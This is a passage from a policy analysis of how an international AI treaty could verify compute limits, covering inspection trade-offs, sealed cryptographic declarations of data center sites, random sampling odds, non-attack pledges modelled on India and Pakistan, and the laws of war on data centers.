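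The two parties may also have different amounts to hide. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that both arm and monitor each other, and find that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either one. They expect the trade-off to be milder in open societies where private companies own the inspected sites, because those sites hold fewer other secrets and outsiders already know more. Most American data centers fit this description better than Chinese ones do. During the Cold War, the United States favored inspections partly because its openness put it at a disadvantage, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. The United States and China could easily take the same positions.

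### Technologies with civilian uses

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe apply the same trade-off to AI in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, and they are pessimistic. They argue that monitors need to see more when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and that what monitors see reveals more about other things when armies and economies use the technology widely.

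Long-range missiles were fairly easy to control by this standard. In the 1960s, military missiles and civilian space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos in remote areas, while space rockets still launched above ground. Nuclear technology is harder to control, because an enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or for bombs. But most nuclear work takes place in dedicated facilities, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces.

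Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is difficult in both respects. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and almost every industry and weapon system may come to use one. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control. Instead of limiting AI itself, they propose that a cartel of leading states and companies mark military systems, for example with watermarks or separate hardware, so that others could at least recognize them.

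Their argument is strongest against a treaty that restricts military AI and permits civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would need to know how much computation a model took, which leaves physical evidence, but not what the model was for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that data centers and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but warns that such research needs relatively few chips and seems harder to detect than the activities that past treaties covered. The dead zone may therefore be a good description of research on algorithms but a poor one of a 100-megawatt training cluster.

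Location declarations also reveal much less than the inspections Vaynman and Volpe have in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Under its scheme, states declare most existing computing capacity when they join, which brings it under monitoring, and the search for hidden chips covers the rest. Much of the verification would therefore start from a list of sites and chips, which contains no algorithms or training data.

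Baker and colleagues describe more than 20 mechanisms, in six layers, for the checks that do involve a developer's secrets. These mechanisms make it hard to accept Vaynman and Volpe's claim that the security risks of monitoring will "inevitably" outweigh its benefits, but they don't refute it, because many of them still need research.

The point about how widely AI is used is harder to answer. A silo holds a missile and nothing else of interest to an inspector, but a cloud data center may serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day, so even a count of its chips reveals something about all three.

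The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) makes the more basic objection that it is a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, when the real competition is over industrial inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a good argument against expecting a treaty to control everything AI does, but a weaker one against counting chips, because chips are among the inputs NIPP lists.

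### Would the bargain last?

Missile silos do not move, and for most of START's life the parties could expect one hidden missile to make little difference to the balance between them. An AI treaty could become harder to sustain over time, either because cheating becomes faster or the disclosed data becomes more revealing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause in frontier AI development between two countries. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the leader. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring required to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months.

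Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, so the real limit could come sooner. But the example also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout the pause. A treaty that also restricted chip production would slow that growth, so the limit would come later.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what disclosed data could reveal under a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and supply records of how their chips are used. The AI systems that search these records for violations could also find information the owner did not mean to reveal. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, hiring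 and publications, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready. A rival can also store the data and analyze it again years later with better tools.

Daley thinks this could start a vicious circle. A state that fears such inferences discloses less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original fear worse. His historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Neither number came from the science, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

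Coe and Vaynman's history gives some reason for optimism. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the first SALT agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. When a state can see more from outside, it needs less access to the other side's territory. Daley accepts that new technology can reduce intrusion but calls this "only half of the ledger."

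In the model, the outcome depends on whether better analysis improves detection more than it improves A's prospects in a conflict. Suppose better analysis raises the detection rate in the earlier example from 63% to 90%. If it also raises A's value from conflict to 5.2 and lowers B's to 3.1, the deal survives, because it now needs a detection rate of about 71%. If it raises A's value to 5.3 instead, no detection rate is high enough. Daley shows that the second result is possible, but he has no evidence that it is more likely. He also notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, though not against a determined state.

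His argument applies much more to continuous records of chip use than to a list of addresses, which changes slowly and gives an analyst few patterns to study. Better analysis also helps a rival combine power data, satellite images and sales records to find undeclared sites. Declaring sites adds less risk when a rival can already find many of them this way.

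## How could a declaration reveal less to an attacker?

An AI declaration would add risk mainly by revealing small sites that rivals have not found and details that satellites can't show. A treaty could allow countries to withhold or delay much of this information and still let inspectors count chips, but most ways of doing so also make some kinds of cheating harder to detect.

### Who may see the list

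An AI treaty could copy New START's ban on publishing the other side's coordinates. The ban would hide sites from outside states and criminals but not from the treaty partner. It would also hide the list from people who could help check it. A technician who sees racks of chips in a warehouse can't tell whether the warehouse is on a secret list, so the treaty would need a confidential channel where people could submit addresses for officials to compare with the list. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes such a channel for whistleblowers.

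Declarations would be harder to keep secret under an agreement with more members than New START's two. Either New START party could answer a leak by leaking the other's data, but nobody could retaliate this way against a member state with no large data centers. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each government that receives a list has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1% with one recipient and 26% with 30.

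An international agency could hold the lists so that members never see each other's. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. They also mention a common rule in intelligence sharing that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplying agency's permission. But the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, and a thief who broke into an agency's computers could take every member's list at once.

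Daley proposes a jointly run secretariat that receives only narrowly specified records. Under a principle he calls filterability, the inspected state can check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on, so it doesn't have to rely on a promise of discretion. This could work well for records of chip use, which software can reduce to a yes or no. It works less well for addresses, because an inspector who visits a building knows where it is.

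One improvement on New START would cost verification nothing: an AI treaty could state that the ban on publication continues after the treaty expires.

### What each entry contains

Inspectors need a site's location and chip count. The declaration can leave out the floor plan, the backup power supply and the place where the owner stores model weights, which would help a saboteur or thief more. To rule out hidden rooms, inspectors could study the building plans on site and leave them there. The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids inspectors to remove data from a training facility.

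*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting inspections further. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. They would learn little about the rest of the building. But this approach needs monitoring equipment that a capable state can't fool, and it exempts smaller clusters from inspection, though they are the easiest to hide.

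START's practice of rounding coordinates to the nearest minute would be pointless for a famous campus, but it could protect a small site in a city. At 40 degrees north, a one-minute rectangle covers about 2.6 square kilometers and may contain thousands of buildings. The owner could give inspectors the exact address on the day of their visit. But if a rival found an undeclared cluster in the same rectangle, the owner could claim it was the declared one. To prevent this, the owner would have to commit to the exact address in advance without revealing it, which cryptography makes possible.

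*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how chips might eventually prove their approximate locations by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of the server's signal must be within 100 kilometers of the server. This could confirm which region a chip is in without revealing its address. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place, and the paper estimated in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away.

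### Keeping AI sites apart from military ones

Like Harack and colleagues, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities. The purpose is to protect military secrets from inspectors, rather than the data centers from attack. Scher and colleagues propose that governments avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. They cite START as a precedent, because it made monitoring easier by banning ICBMs from space launch facilities.

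Unlike the other measures, separating AI chips from other computers helps verification. Inspectors can interpret a building's power use more easily if it holds only AI chips, and they learn less about the hospitals and banks whose computers would otherwise share the building. The burden falls mainly on owners, since AI chips often share data centers with other computers today. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the two could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

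It is less clear whether separation also reduces the danger of attack. An enemy has less reason to strike a civilian data center with no military neighbor. But military AI still needs data centers, and separation could make them easier to identify. The register could list military sites without labeling them, but the lighter inspections that the draft allows at sensitive sites would probably reveal which ones they are.

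### Declaring in stages

The appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues would phase in monitoring by cluster size, starting on the first day with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s and reaching those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The largest clusters come first because they can break the training limits fastest and are the easiest to find. This order would also suit owners who fear attack, since rivals already know about most of the large sites. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

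A treaty could instead let an owner wait to declare a site until it meets an agreed security standard. This would help most against theft, because declaring an address adds more risk when the building is poorly guarded. But an owner who wanted to keep a site off the list could leave it insecure, so the treaty would need a deadline after which the owner of a substandard site would have to move the chips there elsewhere. The draft similarly lets large data centers keep their chips only if their owners can add the required monitoring and physical security.

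The security standard that sites must meet before states declare them can't be set too high. If states waited for SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable governments, many sites might remain undeclared until 2028 or later. Agreeing on inspections can also take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model agreement for inspections. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a similar delay would outlast several generations of them.

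### Sealed declarations

A state that declares its sites one at a time can change the rest of its list as it goes. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way to prevent this, designed for North Korea. The United States had asked North Korea to declare its entire nuclear program at the start of any deal, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if talks collapsed.

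Their method uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of a hidden record. A hash function produces the code from a text of any length. If the author changes one letter, the code changes completely, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

1. The owner lays a grid over a map of the country. For North Korea, a grid with one-minute spacing has 151,200 points.
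2. The owner writes an entry for every point. If there is a site, the entry gives its type, coordinates and status, along with the code of a second text that lists what the site holds. If there is no site, the entry records that. The owner adds a secret random number. It also adds a random number from the inspectors, which proves that it did not write the entry before receiving that number.
3. The owner computes a code for each entry, combines the codes in pairs to compute new ones, and repeats this until a single code remains. It gives only this top code to the other side.
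4. To open an entry, the owner reveals its text and the 18 codes that connect it to the top. The other side recalculates the top code and checks that it matches. It learns nothing about the other sites.
5. The owner reveals the second text before an inspection, and inspectors compare it with what they find.

Parties to an AI treaty could exchange top codes when they signed and start opening entries only after ratification. If ratification failed, each party would have only a code it could not read. Under START's timetable, it would have kept the other's site diagrams.

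The owner's random number has to be secret because a hash function hides only texts that are hard to guess. If entries were hashed without that number, an attacker could write out a likely entry for each of the 151,200 points, compute the codes and look for matches. A laptop could do this in less than a second. The same attack would work on data centers. There are only tens of thousands in the world, so even if the attacker had to try 100,000 possible chip counts for each, a good graphics card would need only seconds. A secret random number of 256 bits prevents this because it has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

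Entries for empty points need secret numbers too, because when the owner opens one entry, they also reveal the code of the neighboring entry. If all empty entries had the same code, the other side could tell whether that neighbor was empty.

Data centers often stand close together, as they do in Northern Virginia, so an AI treaty would need a finer grid to avoid exposing several sites with one entry. A grid ten times finer in each direction would have 100 times as many points, but each proof would be only about seven codes longer.

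If the United States suspected a site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. If the site was in the declaration, inspectors would visit it later. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. North Korea could not add the site after the challenge, because the top code would no longer match.

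A rival could also use challenges to search for targets, since every answer confirms whether a location is on the list. A treaty would have to limit the number of challenges. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, limits challenge inspections to 20 per country each year.

The method can't find undeclared sites. If the owner leaves out a secret data center, the entry for its location will show nothing there, and nobody has a reason to open it until other evidence points to the place. Twenty random challenges on the North Korean grid would have about a 1 in 7,600 chance of hitting a particular hidden site. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task for intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviewers. But a sealed declaration makes their evidence more damaging, because an owner caught with an undeclared site can't claim to have declared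 it.

### What a random sample catches

Opening entries at random tests whether the sealed list is true. Suppose a country declares 40 sites and four of the entries are false, perhaps because they list chips that the owner has moved to a secret data center. Inspectors open eight entries at random and visit the sites. The chance that all four false entries are among the 32 that stay sealed is:

(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 0.39

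Inspectors therefore have about a 61% chance of catching at least one false entry, assuming they recognize one when they visit. The table shows how the chance changes with the number of entries they open.

| Entries opened out of 40 | One false entry | Four false entries | Eight false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 36% | 61% |
| 8 | 20% | 61% | 86% |
| 16 | 40% | 88% | 99% |

Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating but can easily miss one false entry, which could conceal several thousand missing chips. It also gradually reveals the locations. If inspectors open eight new entries every year, they will know all 40 after five years.

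The odds also depend on who chooses the entries. Philippe and colleagues expect that the inspected state may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A cheating owner would open its 36 true entries first, and the inspectors would find no violation until the end. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest using a public source of random numbers. In their example, a state limits its silo-based missiles without a treaty and periodically shows that randomly selected silos are empty, which satellites photograph. Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a data center, so an AI treaty would still need inspectors.

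Chips are also easier to move than missiles. The North Korean plan depends on weapons staying in place and on satellites watching for traffic between sites. A chip owner might truck chips to a site after learning that inspectors had chosen it. Listing serial numbers in the sealed entries and sending inspectors within hours would make this harder. The owner would also have to seal a new list whenever chips moved for legitimate reasons. Philippe and colleagues would include the previous code in each new one, so that the owner could not change earlier lists.

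A newer technique, described in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden record satisfies a rule without revealing the record. An AI treaty could use such a proof to show that the sealed chip counts add up to the declared national total. The proof would cover only the numbers the owner entered, so inspectors would still have to check some of them at the actual buildings.

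All of this relies on the hash function remaining secure. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, with each side choosing one it trusts, and making new commitments if doubts arise. New commitments would stop the owner from altering its list, but they would not restore secrecy if someone learned to read the codes the owner had already handed over.

### Promises not to attack

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack those sites. They signed it on December 31, 1988, and have exchanged lists every January 1 since 1992, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026).

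The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as reproduced by NTI, bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. This covers attacks by proxies as well as by the countries' own forces.

Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only one between India and Pakistan that both have carried out without fail, even during crises. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* likewise finds consistent compliance in peace and conflict. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that the agreement also held through the fighting of May 7 to 10, 2025.

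This is the best available evidence that hostile neighbors can exchange locations for decades without attacking the listed sites. It is weaker evidence that the promise protected those sites, because both countries have nuclear weapons and radioactive fallout from a damaged reactor could drift back across the border. A destroyed data center would spread no fallout, so an attacker would have one less reason for restraint.

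The lists may not be complete either. The Stanley Center says only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities. The agreement provides for no inspections, and the governments do not publish the lists, so outsiders can't check which facilities the promise covers.

An AI treaty could protect only declared sites that follow its rules, which would give owners a reason to declare them. But this would be hard to reconcile with the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI hardware if it has credible evidence of a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence. A council reviews the attack only afterward, so a state could lose its protection because of a rival's mistaken judgment. Requiring a ruling before an attack would make the protection more reliable, but it would give a real violator more time.

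The promise would also have to mention theft explicitly, and even then a victim that never noticed a theft could not complain about it.

### Do the laws of war protect data centers?

Existing law protects civilian data centers from deliberate attack, but the protection depends on their use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. A data center that runs an army's targeting software probably qualifies, while one that serves only hospitals and banks does not. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but its basic rules bind them as customary law.

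A data center that serves both a bank and an army can be a lawful target. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and cancel the attack if the harm would be excessive. The protocol gives extra protection to dams, dikes and nuclear power stations but does not mention data centers. It also requires governments to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as they can, which is another argument for separation.

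A register that identified civilian sites would make it harder for an attacker to claim it had hit one by mistake. It could not stop an attacker that did not care whether a site was civilian, as Iran apparently did not when it bombed Amazon's data centers.

The law is less helpful against digital attacks. Governments disagree about whether data counts as an object that these rules protect, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack that only corrupts model weights would be illegal. The laws of war also do not ban spying, and copying weights does no physical damage.

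In peacetime, the UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Scher and colleagues justify strikes on superintelligence projects as self-defense. This is a broad reading, since the Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense.

### A combined design and three adversaries

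Suppose a country has ten large compute sites and 40 small ones. It declares the large sites to its treaty partner when the treaty enters into force, giving addresses and chip counts but no layouts or storage locations for weights. It seals the entries for the small sites when it signs, and inspectors open eight at random each year. Each small site must meet a security standard by the time its entry is opened. The country also keeps military computing separate, and the parties promise not to publish each other's lists or attack sites that comply. This would require changing the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives Washington and Beijing the whole register.

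| Measure | Treaty partner | Outside state | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | No help | Helps until the list leaks | Helps until the list leaks |
| Less detail | Helps against sabotage and theft on site | Makes a leak less useful | Makes a leak less useful |
| Separation | Protects military secrets during inspections | Gives less reason to strike civilian sites | Little help |
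| Security before declaration | Some help, but this is the hardest thief to stop | Helps | Helps most |
| Sealed entries | Help until inspectors open them | Leave fewer addresses to leak | Leave fewer addresses to leak |
| Promise not to attack | Helps while the treaty lasts | No help unless the state joins | No help |

The treaty partner learns more than any other adversary. In the first year, it receives ten addresses that it almost certainly had already and eight that may be new. If the treaty collapses that year, the addresses of 32 small sites are still sealed. All of them are revealed within five years, so the sealed list protects the owner mainly in the early years, when neither side has much experience of the other's compliance. Delaying disclosure may also make the treaty easier to sustain because, by the logic of Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty that reveals fewer addresses could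 deter cheating with fewer inspections.

An outside state has to rely on leaks and its own intelligence. A leak of the addresses disclosed in the first year would expose 18 sites instead of 50. None of these measures would hide the largest campuses, such as the one Iran found near Abu Dhabi. Air defenses and shielding would protect these campuses better than any rule about the declaration.

The security standard protects the owner against criminals better than secrecy does, because they are more likely to break in over a network. But criminals might steal a list of sites to sell it. The sealed declaration would create a particularly valuable target, the owner's file of entries and secret numbers, which reveals all 50 sites. The owner can keep that file offline but needs more than one copy. If it lost the secret numbers, it could no longer open its entries, and its treaty partner couldn't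 tell the accident from cheating.
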